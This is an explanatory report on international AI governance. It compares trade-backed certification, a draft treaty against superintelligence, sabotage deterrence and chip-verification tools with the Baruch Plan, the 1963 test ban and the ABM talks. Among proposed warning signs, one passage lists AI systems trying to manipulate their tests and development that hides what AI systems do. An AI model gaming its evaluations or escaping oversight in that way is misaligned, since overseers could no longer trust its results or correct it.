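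| Trigger | Lack of a certificate | For chip denial, staying outside; for force, credible evidence of work on superintelligence | A project that a rival thinks too dangerous |
| How it ends | The country passes an audit | Chip denial ends on joining; force ends when the work stops | The project stops, or inspections reassure the rival |
| Gain from joining | Markets, chips and technical help | Supervised use of chips | Nothing to join, but inspections can protect ordinary data centres |

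### Certification backed by trade

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. Each country would license its own developers and data centres. The organization would check that the country's rules met a common minimum and that its regulators enforced them. One possible standard would require a licence for any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations. The scheme covers only civilian AI because Trager and colleagues expected military arms control to take longer.

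Members would refuse to import goods that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The usual model for such a penalty is the Montreal Protocol, which banned trade with non-members in chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Trager and colleagues drew more on shipping, aviation and finance. The International Maritime Organization audits countries but leaves enforcement to ports, which detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short of its standards. China already applies a similar rule in aviation, accepting foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet the international minimum.

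Joining would also bring help. A country without expert regulators could ask the organization to monitor its companies. After a 2016 audit found safety problems in Kyrgyzstan, the international aviation body sent staff, and four countries, including the United States, contributed experts to train local officials.

Punishment under treaties is often weak, because each member hopes that others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggested making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with outsiders would lose its own certificate. Punishment would then happen unless countries organised to prevent it. But members would depend heavily on one another. If one or two large markets left, others might follow, and the agreement might not survive.

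It is also unclear who would run the organization. The great powers share an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries, which makes nuclear inspections easier to govern. Their interests in AI differ more, and some might use audits to learn about a rival's best companies.

### How large would the trade penalty have to be?

Take again the rival for which joining is worth 5 and staying out is worth 7. Suppose that losing all its foreign trade in AI goods would cost it 5, and that the cost is proportional to the share of this trade that it does with members. If that share is s, then:

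value of staying out = 7 − 5s

The rival joins if this is less than 5, so members must account for more than 40% of its trade. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Share of the rival's AI trade that members need |
|---|---|
| As above | more than 40% |
| Audits cut the rival's fear of being cheated from 20% to 5% | more than 25% |
| The rival can replace half of what it loses | more than 80% |
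| Existing chip controls cause 3 of the 5 points of loss and continue after it joins | no share is enough |

In the second row, better checking raises the value of joining to 5.75, so a smaller coalition can succeed. In the last row, the chip controls reduce the value of joining to 2. Even if every other country takes part, staying out is also worth 2, so the rival has no reason to prefer joining.

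The last row is probably closest to China's position. Trager and colleagues expected that a country would need a certificate to buy restricted AI technology, but that having one would not guarantee access, because governments restrict these exports for other reasons too. China might still be unable to buy the best chips even with a certificate. To make the penalty conditional, Washington would have to promise to relax its controls once China qualified.

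Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that America should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling", which needs no new organization, to encourage a mutual deal. The penalty would be conditional, because America would give up the throttling in exchange for pacing. But China could respond by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025.

### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for a much stricter regime in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction. The treaty would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades.

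The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models, but research that might lead to superintelligence would be illegal.

To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to find and start monitoring every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an owner with fewer chips could not easily break the ban.

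Under the draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and each would have a veto. The 1946 American plan for atomic energy, by contrast, would have allowed no veto over sanctions.

A country that stayed outside the agreement would face two kinds of penalty. Under the first, members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines to make them, simply because it had not joined. Once it joined, it could normally buy chips from other members, but it would need the council's consent to buy the machines.

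The other penalty is force, which the draft calls "Protective Actions". Any member could use force if it had credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence or was about to. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it could launch cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. This meets Schelling's requirement that a threat come with a definite demand.

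The council would review each attack afterwards. Since it acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Members could also use force against a member that cheated, so joining would not make a country immune from attack.

A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking machines. Otherwise it could join, collect chips and leave. But a government that fears being cheated may not want to enter an agreement it can leave only by disarming. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such rules can fail. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and the UN sanctions that followed its 2006 nuclear test did not stop its weapons programme.

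The draft's penalties would do little to persuade China or America to join, because the plan starts with both as members. Scher and colleagues expected the two governments to agree once their leaders understood the danger, but judged in 2025 that neither was worried enough. The penalties would mainly stop other countries from overtaking the two rivals. Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by America alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause might last a couple of years if nobody enforced it in other countries. Protection against third countries would therefore make a deal more valuable to both rivals, but both would already have to want one.

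### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, relies on threats alone. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that built a superintelligence would have its rivals at its mercy if it kept control, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Rivals would therefore wreck the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would not start one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position.

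The attacks they describe form a ladder:

1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

A country could avoid attack by abandoning its project or by showing that it was not building anything dangerous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of attack would therefore give states leverage to demand inspections. A government might admit foreign inspectors to prevent the bombing of a data centre used only to answer customers' questions. If this worked, threats could lead governments that did not trust each other to accept verified limits, the strongest step of joining.

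They reject a voluntary halt because, in their view, armed forces want the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They conclude that states will break treaties that aren't backed by the threat of force. The argument supports some kind of penalty but does not show that a trade penalty would be too weak.

The trigger is the least developed part of the plan. A "destabilizing" project is any project that a rival finds intolerable, and a government cannot avoid crossing a threshold that nobody has defined. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list defining thresholds among the problems that have no neat technical solution.

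### Could threats of sabotage start a war?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that such threats could lead to military escalation. The danger would grow if companies learned to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, because missiles would then be the only credible threat left.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest several ways to limit escalation. States can explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that a cyberattack is not mistaken for the start of an invasion. They can build data centres far from cities. They can also improve their cyberattacks so that they do not need missiles, and agree not to fortify their projects. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and insiders could still sabotage it.

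These answers are hard to reconcile with the same strategy's call for strong security to keep terrorists from stealing powerful models. Companies would have to build computers that a rival's intelligence service could break into but terrorists could not.

Covert sabotage is also a weak deterrent. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang count this as an advantage because it hides the attack and limits the diplomatic damage. But a government that blames a software fault will fix it and try again. To deter anyone, the saboteur has to let the victim know it was attacked, which brings back the risk of retaliation.

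Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, members would promise in advance not to retaliate against a justified attack. This promise might calm a dispute between members, but a state outside the treaty would not have made it and might have nuclear weapons.

### Could a great power ignore the penalties?

A great power might accept the losses or organise its own bloc. Many people in China already see the American-led approach to AI as an exclusive system of rules and alliances, according to an essay in China-US Focus. They would see a certificate that China needed from America's allies in much the same way. Beijing could write rival standards and offer its open-weight models to any country that lacked a certificate. China would then replace some of its lost trade, as in the third row of the table.

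One reply is to make the coalition too large to avoid. Shlomit Wagman (2026), who chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, takes that body as a model in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*. The task force sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, assesses countries and publishes lists of those with weak controls. Wagman says it changed behaviour on a large scale without waiting decades for countries to ratify a treaty. More than 120 countries have adopted the cryptocurrency rules she helped write. For AI, she proposes giving countries that comply access to markets and cooperation, while those that refuse face increasingly serious consequences. She thinks an understanding between America and China is essential, but that only a wider group, such as the G20, could keep up the pressure.

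The financial precedent is weaker for great powers. A small economy usually needs foreign banks more than the banks need its business, but this is not true of China or the United States. Either country could also object in the G20 to a penalty against it.

Most of these plans assume that the country outside the agreement is not the United States. Yet Donald Trump opposed global limits on AI in November 2026. If other countries certified one another without the United States, they would have to refuse American AI and might lose access to Nvidia's chips. They would probably suffer more than the United States would.

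### Could anyone see a violation?

Governments must also be able to observe the conduct they want to punish. Scher and colleagues think governments can easily find data centres with 100,000 advanced chips and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their proposed legal limit is 16 chips. To help detect smaller sites, they would use sales records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad. Inspectors could also make up to 20 surprise visits a year to each member.

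Inspectors would have no right to visit a country that had never joined the agreement, so evidence of a secret project there would have to come mainly from satellites and spies. A member might therefore have to decide whether to bomb a data centre there on weaker evidence than it would have about one in a member country.

Progress in software makes the problem harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years, 16 chips could do in 27 days what once took them two years. They therefore propose banning some research. A government can hide a few researchers more easily than a data centre, but Scher and colleagues argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview and watch.

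A cruder limit would be easier to observe. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Continuations, proposes that America and China limit the electrical capacity of new data centres, measured in gigawatts. Satellites can detect buildings of that size and the heat they give off. Inspectors would visit declared sites and account for chips, much as nuclear inspectors do for uranium and plutonium. Other countries are far behind, so they might be allowed to build more, which would give them a reason to join without a threat. But a limit on electricity would allow more computing as chips became more efficient, and it would not restrict improvements in software.

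### A pact that does not require trust

Three days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, set out a pact for governments that expect each other to cheat. She would not have them negotiate a permanent speed limit. They would agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development would slow or stop when the signs appeared. Her examples include:

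- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by themselves
- more sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- methods of development that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing

The brakes would apply when danger was outpacing safeguards, before anyone had built the dangerous system. The two governments would need only a shared wish to avoid catastrophe, even if they disagreed about censorship, surveillance or military AI.

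Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences severe enough, that keeping the agreement is the rational choice. Suppose a country gains 3 from cheating if nobody notices and loses 6 if others catch it. A one-in-three chance of detection then removes the expected gain. If the loss rises to 12, a one-in-five chance is enough. Harsh penalties can therefore make up for weak inspection, but they also do more harm when an accusation is false, and weak inspection makes false accusations more likely.

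Some of her warning signs would be easier for a foreign government to check than others. It might notice a large purchase of chips, but it could not easily tell how much of a company's research was being done by AI, or whether a model had tried to cheat in a test. Amodei's outside evaluators would see such things, but Wagman points out that they solve the problem only inside the company. Beijing would still have to believe what evaluators in California reported. The two sides would also need a way to settle whether a sign had appeared, since the country that was ahead would usually have the most to lose by slowing down.

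### Verification technology in 2026

Engineers are building tools that could replace some of this trust. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes three claims that such tools might check:

- A group of chips is only running existing models, not training new ones.
- The model on those chips is the one that passed certain safety tests.
- A training run is using the code and data that the parties agreed on.

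Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Devices on the cables copy the data passing between machines. Inspectors can then repeat some of the calculations on other chips and check whether the results match what the operator declared. The operator does not have to publish its model or its customers' data. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such methods and publishes the results, including failures.

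This is real progress, but Amodo reports work on racks of servers, not on a full-size data centre, and it has a commercial interest in the field. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that secure monitoring built into chips was probably two to five years away, and that inspectors would need continuous physical access to the machines until then. The tools also check only chips that inspectors know about. An agreement reached in the next year or so would have to rely largely on satellites, informants, trade records and visits.

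Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander of the Brookings Institution would put less weight on verification. According to a summary by PYMNTS, they think regular technical exchanges between America and China are a more realistic way to build trust than a formal agreement. A Bloomberg column republished by Jewish World Review argues nearly the opposite, that trust is unrealistic but the two sides can make their work visible to each other. It cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that China's monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The column concludes that Chinese officials already take the risks seriously but doubt that "AI safety" means anything other than holding China back.

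Inspections cannot remove that doubt, because they show whether a country is keeping an agreement, not whether the agreement is fair. Scher and colleagues' draft does more to address it, by giving China the same veto as America. Certification would do less if the chip controls stayed in place. The technical exchanges that MacCarthy and Schonander favour could also help with verification, if engineers from both countries used them to test the monitoring equipment together. Otherwise, Beijing would have little reason to rely on devices that only Americans had built and tried to break.

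## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and the test ban of 1963

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, its first plan to control nuclear weapons. It offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled the technology everywhere. Soviet leaders saw the plan as a scheme to keep them from getting a bomb of their own, and refused. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy made a friendly speech about the Soviet Union and stopped American nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Eight weeks later the two countries and Britain signed a test ban treaty. The contrast seems to favour diplomacy, but Kennedy was also asking the Soviet Union for much less than the Baruch Plan had.

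### Baruch's order of steps

A State Department committee, advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, drafted the original plan in March 1946. Its members thought inspectors alone could not stop a government from diverting uranium out of its own plants. They wanted an international authority to own the mines and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed. The committee hoped this would make joining less frightening, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology*.

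President Truman then gave the job of presenting the plan to Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted. Baruch made it tougher. His speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), set out roughly this order:

1. Governments agree on a charter for the authority, with fixed punishments for violators.
2. The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and begins to take control of them.
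3. It takes over the management of dangerous plants, and licenses and inspects the rest.
4. Once this system is working, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and hands over its remaining secrets.

Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could veto a punishment. Baruch also said that no veto should protect a country that broke its promise on atomic energy.

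The journalist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace thought this demand was pointless, since if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. But the demand mattered to Moscow, because the United States and its allies had a majority in the United Nations and could have used it to condemn the Soviet Union. Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

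The order of steps was a more serious problem. Wallace wrote that Moscow's only two bargaining cards were American ignorance of its research progress and of its uranium supply. Washington had bombs, factories, long-range bombers and bases across half the globe. It was asking Moscow to reveal this information first, and would then decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since Washington could leave after the early stages having given up very little.

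An invented example shows how much the order could matter. Suppose a completed deal is worth 6 to Moscow, but revealing its secrets costs it 3 if Washington then backs out. If *p* is the chance that Washington carries the deal through, then:

value of joining = 6*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 3

If building its own bomb is worth 2 to Moscow, it gains by joining only when *p*, the chance that Washington keeps the deal, is above 56%. A fairer order of steps might reduce what Moscow loses in an early collapse from 3 to 1, and then *p* would only need to be above 43%. But if its own bomb is worth 7, no order of steps will persuade Moscow to join, because even a deal that Washington is certain to keep is worth only 6.

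### The Soviet counter-proposal and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. His draft convention (reproduced in a Soviet collection of documents on the Marxists Internet Archive) would have banned the production and use of atomic weapons at once. Governments would have had three months to destroy their stocks and six months to pass laws punishing violators. Because the draft provided for no inspections, the United States would have had to give up its only atomic advantage and trust the Soviet Union not to build a bomb in secret. In a telegram to Washington, the American ambassador in Moscow called the draft "thoroughly disingenuous" and said it was meant to obscure the issue of inspection (Smith, 1946).

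Gromyko made a small concession that summer. According to *Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of 31 July in the Papers Past archive, he told a closed meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators. But he said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

The Soviet position on inspection changed further in the autumn. In October, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet Union was in a weak position because it seemed to oppose all verification. About two weeks later, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 9 November he approved a proposal for special inspection bodies under the Security Council. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by David Holloway for the Wilson Center, traces these changes through the cables between Stalin and his foreign minister,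 Vyacheslav Molotov.

Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of the year. On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on his proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the veto over punishments was the only major point of disagreement. Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could take everyday decisions by majority vote, and he asked to go through the American proposals one by one.

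That made the two sides sound closer than they were. Gromyko still wanted to ban the bomb before settling the rest of the control system. The report would let the commission decide when each stage was complete, and Moscow had just seen how the commission voted. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. By early 1947 the plan was dead, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information.

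In June 1947 Moscow offered a more detailed system of control. Countries would keep their own plants and admit international inspectors at regular intervals, with special visits if anyone suspected a violation. A scientist who had advised the French delegation wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that this was very similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States rejected the offer, which did not address its main worry that inspectors could not catch a government cheating in its own plants.

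### Would Stalin have accepted better terms?

Many people blame the Baruch Plan's failure on its terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work by Boudreaux, who concludes that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Boudreaux infers that a rival will not think an AI proposal is fair if it locks in another country's lead. Peter Salib's prediction that China will refuse permanent second place rests on the same idea.

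Others think Stalin would have refused any terms. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and it continued throughout the talks. He did not want foreign inspectors in the country because they might have found the plants and mines that American bombers would need to hit, and could have weakened his control at home. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

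The evidence about Stalin is stronger. The cables show him approving inspections on paper, but Holloway warns that this does not mean he wanted an agreement or thought one possible. He had good reason to appear cooperative in public while his scientists worked on the bomb, and nothing in the record suggests he considered stopping them. Gromyko's recollection is less conclusive than it sounds, since he was speaking long afterwards and described a refusal on both sides. Nobody offered Stalin a fairer order of steps, which would have tested his intentions.

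Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail. By the middle of 1946, American officials had also lost whatever hope they had and were negotiating for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy alone would have produced an agreement. They suggest that it would have taken something like Stalin dying in 1945, or the two countries being equally strong, which would have made a balanced deal easier to find.

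### How much leverage did the monopoly give?

In theory, the United States had more leverage over the Soviet Union in 1946 than it has over China today. It offered to destroy its atomic bombs, which its rival lacked, if Moscow joined the plan, and it could otherwise keep building more. But it would destroy them only as the last step, after a system dominated by America's friends had judged Soviet conduct.

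People who expected the American monopoly on the bomb to make the Soviet Union more cooperative had already been disappointed. Secretary of State James Byrnes began as a hawk but turned to international control in late 1945, after finding that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations.

Some Americans wanted to use their nuclear lead more forcefully. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot called for an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Truman's government never tried this. It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where many of the targets were. The public was tired of war, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Europe in response. American officials also expected their monopoly to last for many years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

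People who want America to build a large lead in AI before bargaining with China face the same difficulty. A leader that feels secure sees little need to concede anything, while its rival has a strong reason to catch up before agreeing to anything. The lead may disappear before either side makes a serious offer. The comparison is imperfect, since Stalin's government was probably more hostile to inspection than most. AI is also harder to hand over to an international authority, because private companies develop it and much of the knowledge is public.

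### Kennedy's speech and the Soviet replies

By 1963 both countries had hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles. They had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1958, partly because tests in the air spread radioactive fallout around the world. Both stopped testing during the talks, but Khrushchev ended the pause in late summer 1961. A Hoover Institution history calls 1961 a terrible year for East-West relations.

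By early 1963 the test ban talks had stalled over inspections. Underground explosions could look like small earthquakes on the instruments of the time, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. It asked for seven visits a year, but Khrushchev offered three and regarded larger numbers as a cover for spying.

In his *American University Commencement* address (1963), given in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He called communism "profoundly repugnant", but said that no government was so evil that its people lacked virtue. He praised the Soviet people's achievements and recalled that no country had suffered more in the Second World War. He announced that America would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not.

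Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the authorities let listeners hear it on the Voice of America without the usual jamming. An American who visited Moscow in 1986 found people still talking about it, according to HuffPost's *Encounters with JFK*. The main events of that year came in this order:

| Date in 1963 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 April | Moscow accepts the idea of a hotline |
| 8 June | Khrushchev agrees to receive American and British negotiators |
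| 10 June | Kennedy gives his speech and announces the halt to atmospheric tests |
| 11 June | Moscow drops its objection to UN observers in Yemen |
| 15 June | Khrushchev welcomes the speech and announces a halt to building strategic bombers |
| 20 June | The two governments sign the hotline agreement in Geneva |
| 26 June | Kennedy attacks communism in a speech in West Berlin |
| 2 July | Khrushchev offers a test ban that leaves out underground tests |
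| 15–25 July | Negotiators in Moscow agree on the treaty |
| 5 August | The three governments sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty |
| 30 August | The hotline opens |
| 10 October | The treaty takes effect |

The first two entries cannot be credited entirely to Kennedy's speech. Moscow had accepted the hotline two months earlier, and Khrushchev had agreed to the negotiations before Kennedy announced them in the speech.

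The hotline was a pair of teleprinter links, not a telephone. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had broadcast one on the radio to save time. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. The hotline did not limit any weapon, and neither would the planned American-Chinese channel for AI incidents.

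### Osgood's theory and Etzioni's test

The American psychologist Charles Osgood had published a plan for ending such a standoff in 1962. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT, and Macmillan, in a psychology textbook, presents it as an alternative to war or surrender. In ordinary negotiations neither side moves until both have agreed. Osgood wanted one side to move first, in small steps, on these conditions:

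- It announces beforehand that it wants to reduce tension, and says what it will do and when.
- It carries out the step on schedule, without waiting for a promise in return.
- It invites the rival to match the step but leaves the rival to choose how.
- It picks steps that the rival can see for itself.
- It keeps enough weapons to defend itself, and responds firmly if the rival takes advantage.
- It makes the next step larger if the rival responds, and can repeat small ones for a while if it does not.

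The method is meant for rivals who keep escalating in response to each other. *Unilateral Initiatives*, an article on the idea, quotes the argument that the arms race itself grew from unilateral steps, as each side built more missiles whenever it saw or suspected that the other had. Osgood hoped that one side's cuts could prompt cuts by the other in the same way. The rival also avoids the humiliation of giving in to a threat, because nobody has demanded anything.

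Safe first steps may not prove much, however, because a government that means to attack can also make a concession that gives up almost nothing. A larger concession is more convincing but leaves the government that makes it exposed. Osgood's answer was to build trust through a long series of steps, which takes time and political patience.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought Kennedy had tested the theory, whether or not he knew of it. In his article *The Kennedy Experiment*, Etzioni treated the speech as the announcement and the halt to atmospheric tests as the first step. Khrushchev also refrained from atmospheric testing and added the gestures over Yemen and bombers. In response, the United States dropped its objection to Hungary's full standing at the United Nations. In the autumn Kennedy approved a large sale of wheat to the Soviet Union.

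An essay for Harvard's Belfer Center agrees that the strategy worked and says that Etzioni missed some of the steps that followed under President Johnson. The two governments also matched each other's cuts in nuclear material production, defence budgets and troops in Central Europe.

Etzioni admitted that the early concessions were mostly psychological. The United States had already run many nuclear tests and was still studying the results from 1962. The Soviet bombers were probably due to go out of production anyway. Washington also kept the option of further testing. A State Department list of documents shows that officials met on 18 June, eight days after the speech, to discuss preparations for tests, including atmospheric tests overseas.

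The exchange slowed that autumn. By Etzioni's account, officials worried that public hopes were running too high, West Germany objected to further deals, and an election year was coming. Kennedy was killed in November. The later and harder part of Osgood's method, in which the steps grow larger, therefore remains mostly untested.

### Other explanations for 1963

The Cuban missile crisis frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev offered three inspections within two months of it. The crisis helps explain why both governments wanted a hotline and a treaty. It explains the summer breakthrough less well, because the test-ban talks had stalled again by spring.

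The Soviet quarrel with China fits the timing of the treaty better. China's leaders accused Khrushchev of being soft on America. On 14 June 1963 they published a long attack on Soviet policy, and a Chinese delegation was in Moscow for hostile talks when the American and British negotiators arrived in July. With the alliance breaking down, Khrushchev had less reason to avoid offending Beijing and more reason to show that his approach to the West brought results. The treaty would also embarrass China, which was preparing its first nuclear test. But when the chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, brought up China's bomb, Khrushchev did not want to discuss joint action against it.

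Leaving out underground tests removed the dispute over inspections. Each side could detect explosions in the air from outside the other's territory, for instance by collecting radioactive dust, so neither had to admit foreign inspectors. The treaty could hardly have happened that summer without this change. Yet the United States and Britain had offered almost the same limited ban in August 1962, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. It was then in the middle of a large series of tests, which ended that December.

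So something other than the terms must have changed in under a year. The end of the Soviet tests, the missile crisis and the break with China can explain most of that change without the speech. The speech probably helped with timing and with politics inside the Soviet Union, where Khrushchev needed to show sceptical colleagues that he could deal with Kennedy. He was flattering a guest when he told Harriman it was the best speech by an American president since Roosevelt, but printing it in full for millions of readers was more deliberate.

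Kennedy's visit to West Berlin gives some idea of how much his friendly tone mattered. On 26 June he told a huge crowd there that anyone who thought the West could work with the communists should come to Berlin. Six days later, in East Berlin, Khrushchev made the offer that led to the treaty. The hostile speech did not stop a leader who already wanted a deal, much as the language of Dario Amodei's essay did not keep Xi Jinping away from Washington in 2026. A friendly speech may also do more when a concession comes with it. Kennedy offered both on the same day in June 1963, so their effects cannot be separated.

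### How much the treaty limited

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It set no penalty for breaking the rules or for staying outside, and any member could leave with three months' notice. In the terms used for AI agreements, the parties took the fourth of the five steps, accepting a binding limit. They could verify compliance without admitting inspectors because of the way fallout spreads.

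Kennedy needed the Senate's consent to the treaty. In return for their support, the military chiefs wanted a vigorous programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, and readiness to resume tests in the air. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. About four-fifths of the more than 1,000 nuclear tests the United States carried out in total were underground.

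The Soviet Union signed the 1963 test ban although America had more weapons. This is consistent with the argument that a rival will not accept second place, because the treaty let Moscow go on testing underground and building missiles. By the 1970s it had caught up in many respects. Later negotiators had to bargain over the weapons themselves.

The ban still did some good. Radioactive fallout declined sharply. France and China refused to sign and tested in the air, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but no country has done so since.

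AI development has no close equivalent of an atmospheric nuclear test. The nearest match to the 1963 treaty would be the proposed limit on the electrical capacity of new data centres, which would still allow improvements in software, much as the treaty allowed underground tests. Such gaps can last a long time. Negotiators did not finish a treaty that also banned underground tests until 1996, and the US Senate rejected it three years later.

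## The missile treaties of 1972 and 1987

After Kennedy, two American presidents won larger Soviet concessions while building weapons. In 1972 Richard Nixon gave up most of a planned missile defence system that worried Moscow. In 1987 Ronald Reagan gave up American nuclear missiles already deployed in Europe. Both times the Soviet Union accepted binding limits, and in 1987 it also let American inspectors into its missile bases. These are the strongest historical cases for the view that a rival accepts limits under firm pressure, although both times the United States also offered to remove the pressure.

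### Why missile defence threatened the balance

By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither had much reason to start a war. Anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads, could upset this balance even though they are defensive.

Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of them. One country then builds 100 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of stopping a warhead. If its rival attacks first with all 1,000 missiles, about 920 warheads get through. But if the country with the interceptors attacks first, its rival has only 100 missiles left to fire back, and about 20 warheads get through. The interceptors therefore give a country little protection unless it attacks first.

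The rival would probably respond by adding warheads to its missiles. Engineers had just made this practical with MIRVs, sets of warheads that are carried by one missile and strike separate targets. With two warheads on each missile, the rival's 100 surviving missiles could fire 200 warheads, and about 120 would get through. The first country would then want more interceptors.

*The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) quotes Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, making this argument to members of Congress in June 1972. Three years earlier, Kissinger had told Nixon that an ABM ban was "probably not in our interest" because it would help the Soviet Union retaliate after an American first strike. Soviet planners therefore had good reason to worry about American missile defence.

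### Safeguard and the Senate

In early 1969 Nixon proposed Safeguard, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors at 12 sites. It was meant to stop accidental launches or a small Chinese attack, and to protect some of America's missile fields. Nixon and Kissinger also wanted it as a bargaining chip, which they hoped to trade for limits on Soviet offensive missiles.

Opponents doubted that such a complicated system would work and feared it would speed up the arms race, according to the National Security Archive, a research group. On 6 August 1969 the Senate voted on an amendment to stop work on Safeguard. Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* reported that it got 50 votes, one short of a majority. Vice President Spiro Agnew voted against it, making the result 50–51, though a tie would have defeated it anyway. A milder amendment, allowing research but not deployment, failed by 49 to 51 the same day,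 according to Voteview's record of Vote 55. If one more senator had supported the first amendment, Nixon might have had nothing to trade in the treaty negotiations.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which Dario Amodei has cited as a precedent for AI, began in Helsinki that November. In April 1970 the Americans offered to limit each country's missile defenses to its capital. Burr thinks Nixon and Kissinger may have expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped them get money from Congress for more sites. But the Soviet delegation showed interest, and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird worried that the news would leak and Congress would stop paying for Safeguard.

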